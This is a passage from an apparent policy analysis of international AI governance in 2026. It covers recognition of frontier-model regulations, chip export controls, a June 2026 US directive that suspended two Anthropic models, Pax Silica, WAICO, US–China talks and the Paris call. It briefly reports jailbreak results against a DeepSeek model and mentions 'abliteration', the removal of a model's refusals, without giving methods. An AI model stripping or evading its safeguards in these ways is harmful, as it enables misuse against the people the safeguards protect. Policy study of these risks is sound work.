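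The main difficulty for other countries is that they can't recognise a review without knowing its procedure and pass mark. Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or European institute might be unable to test an American model before release, even when the developer wants it to. The government could fix much of this by publishing the procedure while keeping the test questions secret, and by telling approved partners which models crossed the threshold and why.

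### A model between two thresholds

Suppose an American company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in the EU, South Korea and the three American states.

The training compute is five times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also fulfil the four duties for models with systemic risk. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, but the four duties still apply unless the Commission agrees.

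The same compute is only half the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws on frontier models and in South Korea's duties for high-compute models, so neither set of rules covers this model. The NSA could still designate it as a covered frontier model, because that designation depends on hacking ability, not training compute.

The company could bring its model under state law without training a new one, because the state laws add the computation used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications to the original total. If the company used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and California's law would apply.

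Mutual recognition would save the company little on the original model, because only the EU imposes substantial duties. If CAISI had already tested the model for dangerous capabilities, the Commission could accept those results and spare the company a second round of testing. But the EU should not treat compliance with Californian law as compliance with its own. California requires nothing for this model, so the company would escape all four European duties.

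Suppose the company then trains a second model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. By 2028, all five jurisdictions would impose duties, and recognition could remove a good deal of repeated work:

| Task | Who requires it for the second model | What recognition could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | EU, all three states; South Korea requires a similar risk-management system | Separate plans, if one document covers the strictest version of each requirement |
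| Capability tests and risk assessment | All five | Repeated tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control |
| Outside check | EU under its code; Illinois | Some repeated collection of evidence, though the European evaluator tests the model and the Illinois auditor checks the company |
| Incident reports | EU, all three states | Separate forms, but not each regulator's need to know |
| Assessment of large-scale manipulation | EU | Nothing |
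| Technical documentation and copyright policy | EU | Nothing |

### How to write a recognition clause

California already has most of the wording needed to recognise another jurisdiction's rules, but it covers only federal law. The state can designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law, so the state can still sue. California must cancel the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

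New York copied this arrangement and added that developers must send the state copies of their federal reports. Illinois extended it to risk assessment and audits, under the heading "Interoperability". None of the three accepts a foreign rule. Legislators could extend the clause by changing "federal" to "federal or approved foreign", although they would also need some way to judge foreign regulators.

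Another Illinois bill shows how a state might recognise foreign rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February and separate from SB 315, would treat a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models. The EU would have no obligation to Illinois in return, so this one-way recognition can be adopted quickly, without negotiation. The bill combined it with protection from liability for critical harms the developer didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, which would have been a generous reward for promising to follow European rules.

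The EU has a recognition mechanism too. It can authorise bodies from countries with which it has an agreement to check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, but the Commission could still consider a foreign test when it judges whether a developer has evaluated its model properly.

A good clause would recognise particular duties and leave the rest of the law in place, which avoids the loophole in the example. It would apply only to regulators that can demand access to the developer, so that a company can't choose a lenient country where it has only a mailing address. It would also give the recognising regulator the underlying results on request and, as the medicines agreement does, preserve that regulator's right to run its own test.

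The US Constitution also constrains American states, barring them from making treaties and requiring the consent of Congress for compacts with foreign powers. But looser arrangements can survive in court. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, and a federal court rejected the Trump administration's challenge to the link in 2020. A clause that recognises foreign rules unilaterally should be legally safer still, though only the federal government could negotiate a binding national commitment in return.

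### Common rules and legal experiments

Companies and the White House complain mainly about the cost of following many different laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes varying state laws as an inconsistent and costly regime, and the administration has tried to override them. Law firms disagree about how serious the variation is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that three largely harmonised laws have created a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for the frontier laws, because a developer can use almost the same safety plan in all three states. The main addition is the Illinois audit.

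Common rules also help regulators, who can combine incident reports, compare test results and share the few people who know how to evaluate a frontier model. Small countries gain the most, because they could not repeat every test themselves.

Experimenting with different AI laws is useful because nobody yet knows which rules prevent harm. CSIS describes how California first tried the most demanding approach, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. The governor vetoed it, then commissioned an expert report that shaped SB 53. Illinois will now test whether yearly audits are workable, which it could not do if every state had been required to copy California in 2025.

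Legislators can also harmonise around a weak rule. New York's original bill would have banned developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed this ban from the final text. CSIS suspects that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", because other bills quickly moved towards it after it passed. CSIS also doubts that the shared duties are sufficient, and cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A country that recognised the common minimum as sufficient would make that minimum harder to raise.

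Repeated testing also has some value. Suppose a test fails to find a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If two countries test separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If one country accepts the other's result instead, the chance of missing it stays at 30%. In practice, testers use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so a second test helps less than this example suggests. The benefit is still large enough to justify some independent tests for the most dangerous capabilities, while countries accept one another's paperwork for everything else.

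National regulation and international cooperation conflict less over definitions than over duties. Illinois kept California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical incident, and added an audit requirement. Researchers will be able to compare the two states because both count the same events. If Illinois had also written its own definitions, its experiment would have been harder to learn from and its reports harder to use abroad. Governments should therefore agree on definitions and report formats early, and let individual countries add stricter duties.

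Thresholds are harder to agree on. The EU's figure covers more models, while the American one spares smaller companies. Recognition can work without either side adopting the other's number, provided that developers report training compute in the same way and each regulator can see which models fall between the two thresholds. California could start on this when it reviews its definitions, which its technology department must do every year from January 2027. The review must take account of international standards and of whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

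## Balancing security controls against claims to development

Mutual recognition helps a company sell the same model in several countries, but a government may want to keep the model, or the chips that trained it, in the country. The same chips can train a hacking model or one that reads X-rays, so refusing to export them blocks both. Poorer countries may then lose a useful technology, and foreign companies may fall behind the exporter's own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar conflict by protecting its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

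### Denial, open access and conditional access

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a detailed case for denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It argues that computing power is the most important input to AI and that companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips. Tighter controls could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments also stopped distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A comfortable lead would relieve the pressure companies feel to release models before testing them properly when a rival is close behind, and would make governments less hesitant to regulate.

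Anthropic adds evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations. When CAISI tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about such models, but Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leaders use it to be more careful, and American companies would still be racing one another.

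*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose American companies their markets, but it gives no figures. Computer security offers a better argument for open access. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Programmers in a country without such a model can't find their own flaws as quickly, while attackers can download something comparable within months, so denying access may hurt defenders more than attackers. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen as fast as a programmer can fix a browser.

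Under conditional access, people can use a model or chip if they accept terms such as identity checks and monitoring. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 honest users and 10 attackers want to use a model, and screening admits 950 of the honest users and 2 of the attackers. Compared with open access, screening turns away 50 honest users to stop 8 attackers, so it is worthwhile if the harm from each attacker is more than 6.25 times the benefit to each honest user. Compared with refusing everyone, it serves 950 honest users but admits 2 attackers, so it is better if the harm is less than 475 times the benefit. The ratio of harm to benefit could be below this range for help with writing fraudulent emails and far above it for help with making a pathogen. A government can therefore sensibly choose open access for one capability, screening for another and denial for a third.

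Conditional access has a serious drawback for the country receiving it, because the supplier can change the conditions or cut off the service. This happened to foreign users of two American models in June 2026.

### Common lists and national licences

The Western allies coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced that system in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India and Russia, but not China. It isn't a treaty, and it works through national law:

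1. Members agree by consensus which items to list, and define them by technical measures such as a computer's speed.
2. Each government writes the lists into its own law. The EU does this with an annex to a regulation that binds all its members.
3. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its national authority for a licence. That government alone decides.
4. Members tell one another about refusals. If one approves a sale of a particularly sensitive item after another refused an essentially identical one in the past three years, it must notify the rest within 60 days.

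The notices discourage governments from undercutting one another, but nobody can overrule a licence. This makes the arrangement easy to join and fairly weak. The need for consensus also gives Russia a veto over new entries, which has become a serious obstacle since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States bypassed the veto by adding its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. It then waived its licence requirement for exports to countries that adopted matching controls. The waiver is a form of recognition, and an AI agreement could similarly reward countries that protect chips or model weights to a shared standard.

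In 2013 Wassenaar's members put export controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", a technology that both attackers and defenders use. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A control on AI models that can hack would need similar exemptions from the start. Wassenaar also exempts software in the public domain, so its lists are poorly suited to controlling models whose weights anyone can download.

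### American chip controls

The main American controls on AI chips are national rules that go beyond Wassenaar's lists. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They rely on a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the basic control starts.

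Until January 2026, the Commerce Department normally refused applications to sell such chips to China. It then began to judge applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. The exporter must have an independent American laboratory test the chips, screen the buyer, and show that American customers won't face delays. It can send China no more than half the volume it sells in the United States. President Trump announced the change in December 2025 and said the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. The government then imposed a tariff at that rate.

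### Whether the controls slow development

The controls have almost certainly reduced China's supply of computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts the total processing performance of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers, but they also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Executives at leading Chinese labs have called the shortage of computing power a chief constraint and blamed export controls for it. They have a commercial interest in getting more chips, but their complaint fits the production figures.

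Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide, which means officials don't know how well their rule is working. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad.

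Controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic substitutes, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Critics conclude that the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese manufacturers still lack the most advanced lithography machines and can't make enough high-bandwidth memory. That reply is convincing for the next few years but less so over a decade, since a guaranteed domestic market helps manufacturers improve.

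The effect on the best Chinese models is much harder to see. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing capacity as China since 2022. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, a developer with a seventh of the compute would be about 15 months behind if capability depended only on training compute. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. The comparison is rough because it treats each country's total as if it all went into one training run, and because American companies keep stronger models private. But the difference between 15 months and three is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers make up for much of their disadvantage, whether through efficient methods, distillation, foreign chips or concentrating their own chips on a few models. Anthropic attributes their success to talent, loopholes and distillation.

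The three-month lag doesn't prove that the chip controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. The evidence is clearer that the controls limit how much AI a country can run than that they limit how capable its best model is. Such a limit is useful against a government that wants to run millions of copies for surveillance or military planning, but it does little against a criminal group that needs one copy of a downloaded model.

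### The June 2026 directive

The United States next applied export law to finished models. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such letters require a single company to get a licence for particular exports, and they take effect without a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees.

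Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The practical difficulty is that AI companies may now need controls that establish their users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), but its letter gave no details, and the government did not publish it.

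The restriction lasted 18 days. On June 26, reports emerged of a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. American companies and government agencies on a list regained access, as did the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

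The power to stop the distribution of a dangerous model within a day is valuable, and most countries lack it. But the directive treated a British hospital and a hostile intelligence service alike, and allied regulators had no published evidence for judging the danger themselves. A country deciding whether to rely on American models would reasonably plan for another interruption, perhaps by keeping an open-weight model as a backup. If that model had weaker safeguards, the directive would have moved users to a less secure option.

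### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and ports. Reports give anywhere from seven to 35 signatories, mostly because governments have signed three different documents:

| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, on supply chains | December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 countries by late June 2026, 25 signatories by August |
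| AI Opportunity Statement, on access to AI and its use | June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration, on protecting technology and infrastructure | November 15, 2026 | 10 |

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, gives the first and last figures for the original declaration and distinguishes it from the 35-country statement. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, gives the figure of 24 in IANS's *AI security* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The remaining differences probably depend on whether the count includes participants that aren't UN member states. The European Commission signed for the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

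The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are the seven founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and describes five proposed working groups. The Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (观察者网, 2026) notes that the signatories have not agreed on a common control list or binding limits on exports to China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week, but on November 25 Science and Technology Daily still counted ten signatories.

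The benefits for members are also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-tracking system, worth up to $50 million, that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that the government had spent any of this money. The tracking system would still be worth having. It would combine customs declarations with cryptographic checks on shipments, and Bean notes that such data could help enforce export controls on chips.

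China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African members. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

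The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither Xinhua report mentions any power to inspect, set binding standards or punish violations. They also don't state how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect, or whether any country has ratified it. Until that is known, it is premature to treat WAICO as a working regulator with 29 members.

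WAICO is a formal organisation with broad aims, while Pax Silica is a looser arrangement whose members control much of the chip supply. According to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the European Commission has confirmed that the original Pax Silica declaration is only a political statement. The article also relays a French complaint that Pax Silica is an attempt to "colonize Europe". Neither bloc is known to require its members to test models, secure weights or report incidents. The 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A foreign regulator can therefore infer almost nothing about how well a country controls AI from its membership of either bloc.

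The blocs partly overlap. Helberg announced in June that Kazakhstan would join Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO and is also in the second phase of the American cargo-tracking plan. Smaller countries evidently want chips and investment from both sides, which gives them some room to ask for better terms.

### Telling a security threat from competition

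Around the end of August 2026, before planned talks with the United States, China Central Television published a post that set two conditions for discussing AI rules. First, the two sides would have to separate any "genuine security threat" from ordinary competition over technology. Second, the United States would have to show that any rules work equally well against its own companies, for example by subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks both sides should begin with a narrow definition of a genuine threat and expand it later.

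The Center also considers the second condition mostly met, because American states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits. That is too generous while the federal testing framework remains secret and the audits are more than a year away. But the first condition is reasonable whatever Beijing's motive for raising it, and governments could make it practical with five questions that outsiders can answer from public evidence:

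1. Has the government named a specific harm and explained how the product contributes to it?
2. Does the restriction follow a published measure of capability or use, so that similar products get similar treatment?
3. Do the government's own companies and citizens face comparable limits?
4. Can a buyer gain access by reducing the risk?
5. Are the terms free of commercial advantages for the country imposing them?

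| Test | January 2026 chip rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Partly. Officials cite military use, but the chips have many civilian uses. | Partly. Officials cited a jailbreak but gave no details. |
| Published measure | Partly. The score is public, but the limit depends on the destination. | No. A private letter named two models. |
| Comparable limits at home | No. American companies can buy stronger chips without similar checks. | Partly. An American company lost its sales, but the order did not restrict American users. |
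| Access after reducing risk | Partly. This is possible for the H200 but not for stronger chips. | Yes. Access returned after officials accepted the safeguards. |
| No commercial advantage | No. The government takes 25%, and American buyers have priority. | Yes, on the public evidence. |

The chip rule appears to serve both purposes. Screening buyers for military links is a security measure, but a 25% payment doesn't make a chip safer. The directive, by contrast, mainly hurt a leading American company, so protecting American industry is an unlikely motive. However, it was poorly justified. A government may have good reason to hide the details of a jailbreak, but it could show them to an allied AI institute and publish that institute's conclusion.

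China would also struggle to pass these tests at times. It tightened its licensing of rare earth exports in 2025 during a tariff dispute, and it would have trouble identifying a new security threat that explained the timing. The San Francisco Declaration makes security concerns harder to separate from economic ones, because its definition of sensitive technologies includes those that could give hostile actors "undue economic leverage". Almost any successful industry could meet that description. An agreement on AI security would do better to list particular dangers, such as help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, and leave economic disputes to trade negotiators.

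### How the Montreal Protocol joined restriction to development

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 faced a similar conflict over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had released most of them, while China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator. The agreement and its later amendments combined three measures:

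- **Grace periods.** Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. Under a later, stricter timetable, rich countries had to stop nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.
- **A fund.** Since 1991, rich countries have paid the extra costs that developing countries incur by switching to other chemicals. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which they did. The budget for 2024–26 was $965 million. Rich and developing countries each hold seven seats on the fund's committee, and neither group can outvote the other.
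- **Trade limits.** Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway.

Every UN member state eventually joined, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals they agreed to control. But smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC. Later work traced much of these emissions to eastern China, and they then fell. It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because chemical companies also developed affordable substitutes. Those substitutes made the bargain possible, since countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators.

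### What could apply to AI

An AI agreement needs its own substitutes, meaning ways to provide the benefits of AI without handing over whatever makes it dangerous. A country could use a model through an interface without holding the weights, or rent time in a monitored data centre without owning thousands of chips. The three Montreal measures would then apply differently to computing power, model access and safety expertise:

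| | Grace period | Fund | Trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | More time to begin reporting, for countries with few advanced chips | Extra cost of securing and monitoring data centres | No large chip sales to countries without equivalent safeguards |
| **Model access** | None for protecting weights | Cheaper use through an interface for hospitals, schools and security teams | Limits on exporting the weights of dangerous models |
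| **Safety expertise** | Time to build a competent regulator | Training, testing tools and visiting specialists | None, apart from details that would help attackers |

Grace periods are the part of the Montreal Protocol that carries over least well to AI security. A country that used few CFCs did little damage during its extra ten years, because the harm grew with the amount released. With AI, attackers anywhere could use a model's weights if a single badly protected copy were stolen. Developing countries could reasonably get more time to write laws and train officials, but any company that holds dangerous weights should protect them from the first day. Until a country can protect such weights, its people could use models hosted elsewhere.

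An AI fund would stay affordable if it followed the Montreal fund's rule of paying only extra costs. If a data centre costs $100 million and the required security adds $8 million, the fund would pay the $8 million and investors would pay the rest. Pax Silica's proposed fund wouldn't cover these security costs because it is meant for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The American government's $250 million would also run out quickly if many countries applied.

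Access through an interface is a good substitute only if it is dependable. After the June directive, buyers will want a written commitment that the supplier's government can suspend service only for listed dangers, must explain its reasons to an independent reviewer, and must restore access within a fixed time unless the reviewer agrees to an extension. The United States would give up some freedom of action by making this commitment, but other countries would then have less reason to build their own frontier models or rely on downloaded ones.

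Expertise is the easiest benefit to share. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that the United States might gain even if China didn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. Its claim that such techniques give no lasting competitive advantage is doubtful, since customers prefer a model that reliably does what they ask, and companies may want to keep secret the methods that achieve this. Governments could begin by sharing publicly funded tests and security practices.

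The exemption for non-members may be the most useful part of the Montreal design. China is unlikely to join an American-led chip agreement, but it could still qualify for chips by accepting the same safeguards and checks as members. If a Chinese buyer met those conditions, Washington could no longer refuse it simply to protect American companies' lead. This would make the exemption a better test than any declaration of whether the controls are about security, and probably the hardest part for American negotiators to accept.

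## Choosing partners and a forum

A chip agreement on the Montreal model would need the United States and China to sign, and most governments can do little to bring that about. In the meantime, they can still choose whom to work with. The United States and China hold talks that other countries cannot join. A group of states and companies signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026. Several governments' AI institutes test models together through a technical network. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting that every member state can attend.

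| | US–China talks | Paris call | Institute network | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Two | Nine states and nine companies on November 10, 2026 | Ten founding members, including the US and the EU | All UN members in the Dialogue, 40 experts on the panel |
| **Legal force** | Political promises | Political promises | None | None |
| **Technical capacity** | High in both countries, with little sharing so far | Comes from the companies and institutes that take part | High in a few institutes | Good scientists but no testing laboratory |
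| **Speed** | Leaders can agree at one summit | Quick to sign, slower to carry out | Months for a joint test | Almost two years from the first decision to the first Dialogue |
| **Link to domestic law** | Each government would have to create one | Companies promise to follow national standards | Regulators can use the results if their law allows it | Very weak |

### Talks between the United States and China

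During a state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping told President Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The two sides also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

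Officials had already discussed AI earlier that month, in what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024. The trade consultations give both sides a reason to keep meeting, but tariff disputes could disrupt the AI talks, and either side could offer a concession on AI security in return for one on trade.

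The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. But Bessent's account of the results, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither a separate round of the dialogue nor an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the November round took place as planned.

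In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that need careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then rejected. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters to other governments because a president who opposes only globalist regulation might still accept an American testing law that they could recognise, but one who opposes all robust regulation would not. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

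The main result on AI was an understanding about military decisions, and Bessent gave two versions of it. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no major military operation should start without a human. Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a target. The understanding is broader but less precise than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also does not affect how companies test models or protect weights.

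Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), their governments will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Naming the officials responsible for the AI dialogue in that plan, and giving them a date for exchanging test methods, would be a modest but useful advance. Otherwise the dialogue depends heavily on the two leaders' continued interest.

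### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, many of them by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a longer list of states from the next day:

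| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| **States on both lists** | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| **States only on the Dutch list** | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| **Companies on both lists** | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| **Company only on the Canadian list** | Sakana AI |

Four research and civil society groups also endorsed it, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

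The signatories made three groups of commitments:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and create a shared public collection, which could include test tools and results.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate". They will keep the ability to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that their laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
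- **Warnings.** The signatories will share information about serious incidents and explore whether they need a new mechanism for it. Governments will give whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks.

The declaration's best feature is its connection to domestic law. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Mistral, a French company, that means promising to obey the EU's AI Act, which already binds it. The promise adds nothing in a country without standards, but it gives the government there a good reason to write some, since developers have publicly agreed to follow them.

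The French group CeSIA objects that the call is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could run the same test, get the same alarming result and make opposite decisions about release. The wording on open-weight models is weaker still. Developers only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Several of the companies that signed publish weights, but the call doesn't commit them to address this danger. The Dutch version of the call includes verification among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

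Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the call although the US government didn't. A European institute could cite this public promise when asking either company for access. But if the US government forbade that access, the companies would have to obey, and its June directive showed how quickly it can cut off foreign users.

The group is also too small to punish anyone through trade. The nine governments on the Dutch list represent about 14% of world economic output, according to International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. In the earlier invented example, a trade club was stable only if the members that remained after a country left held more than 25% of the market. If the rest of the EU joined, the group's share would rise to about 27%. Without Japan, however, it would be only about 24%, so by the example's figures Japan would gain by leaving. Economic output is a rough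 proxy for the size of the AI market, but the shortfall suggests that the Paris group should begin with testing and warnings and leave trade penalties until it has more large members.

### Other plans from middle powers

On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris declaration builds on a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the same appeal. Within seven weeks, middle powers produced two declarations with different signatories. More than a dozen governments apparently care enough to sign the September appeal but have not joined the Paris declaration. Recruiting them would be easier than starting a third declaration.

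Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, make their own case for cooperation among willing states in a joint paper. Both countries signed the Paris call on the first day. They can contribute expertise, money and diplomatic support, but neither has a leading frontier developer, so they have little frontier development to restrain.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed an international body for "technology stability". He considers the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger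 the world's financial system, and national regulators then make those banks hold more capital. The board has no treaty and can't fine a bank itself.

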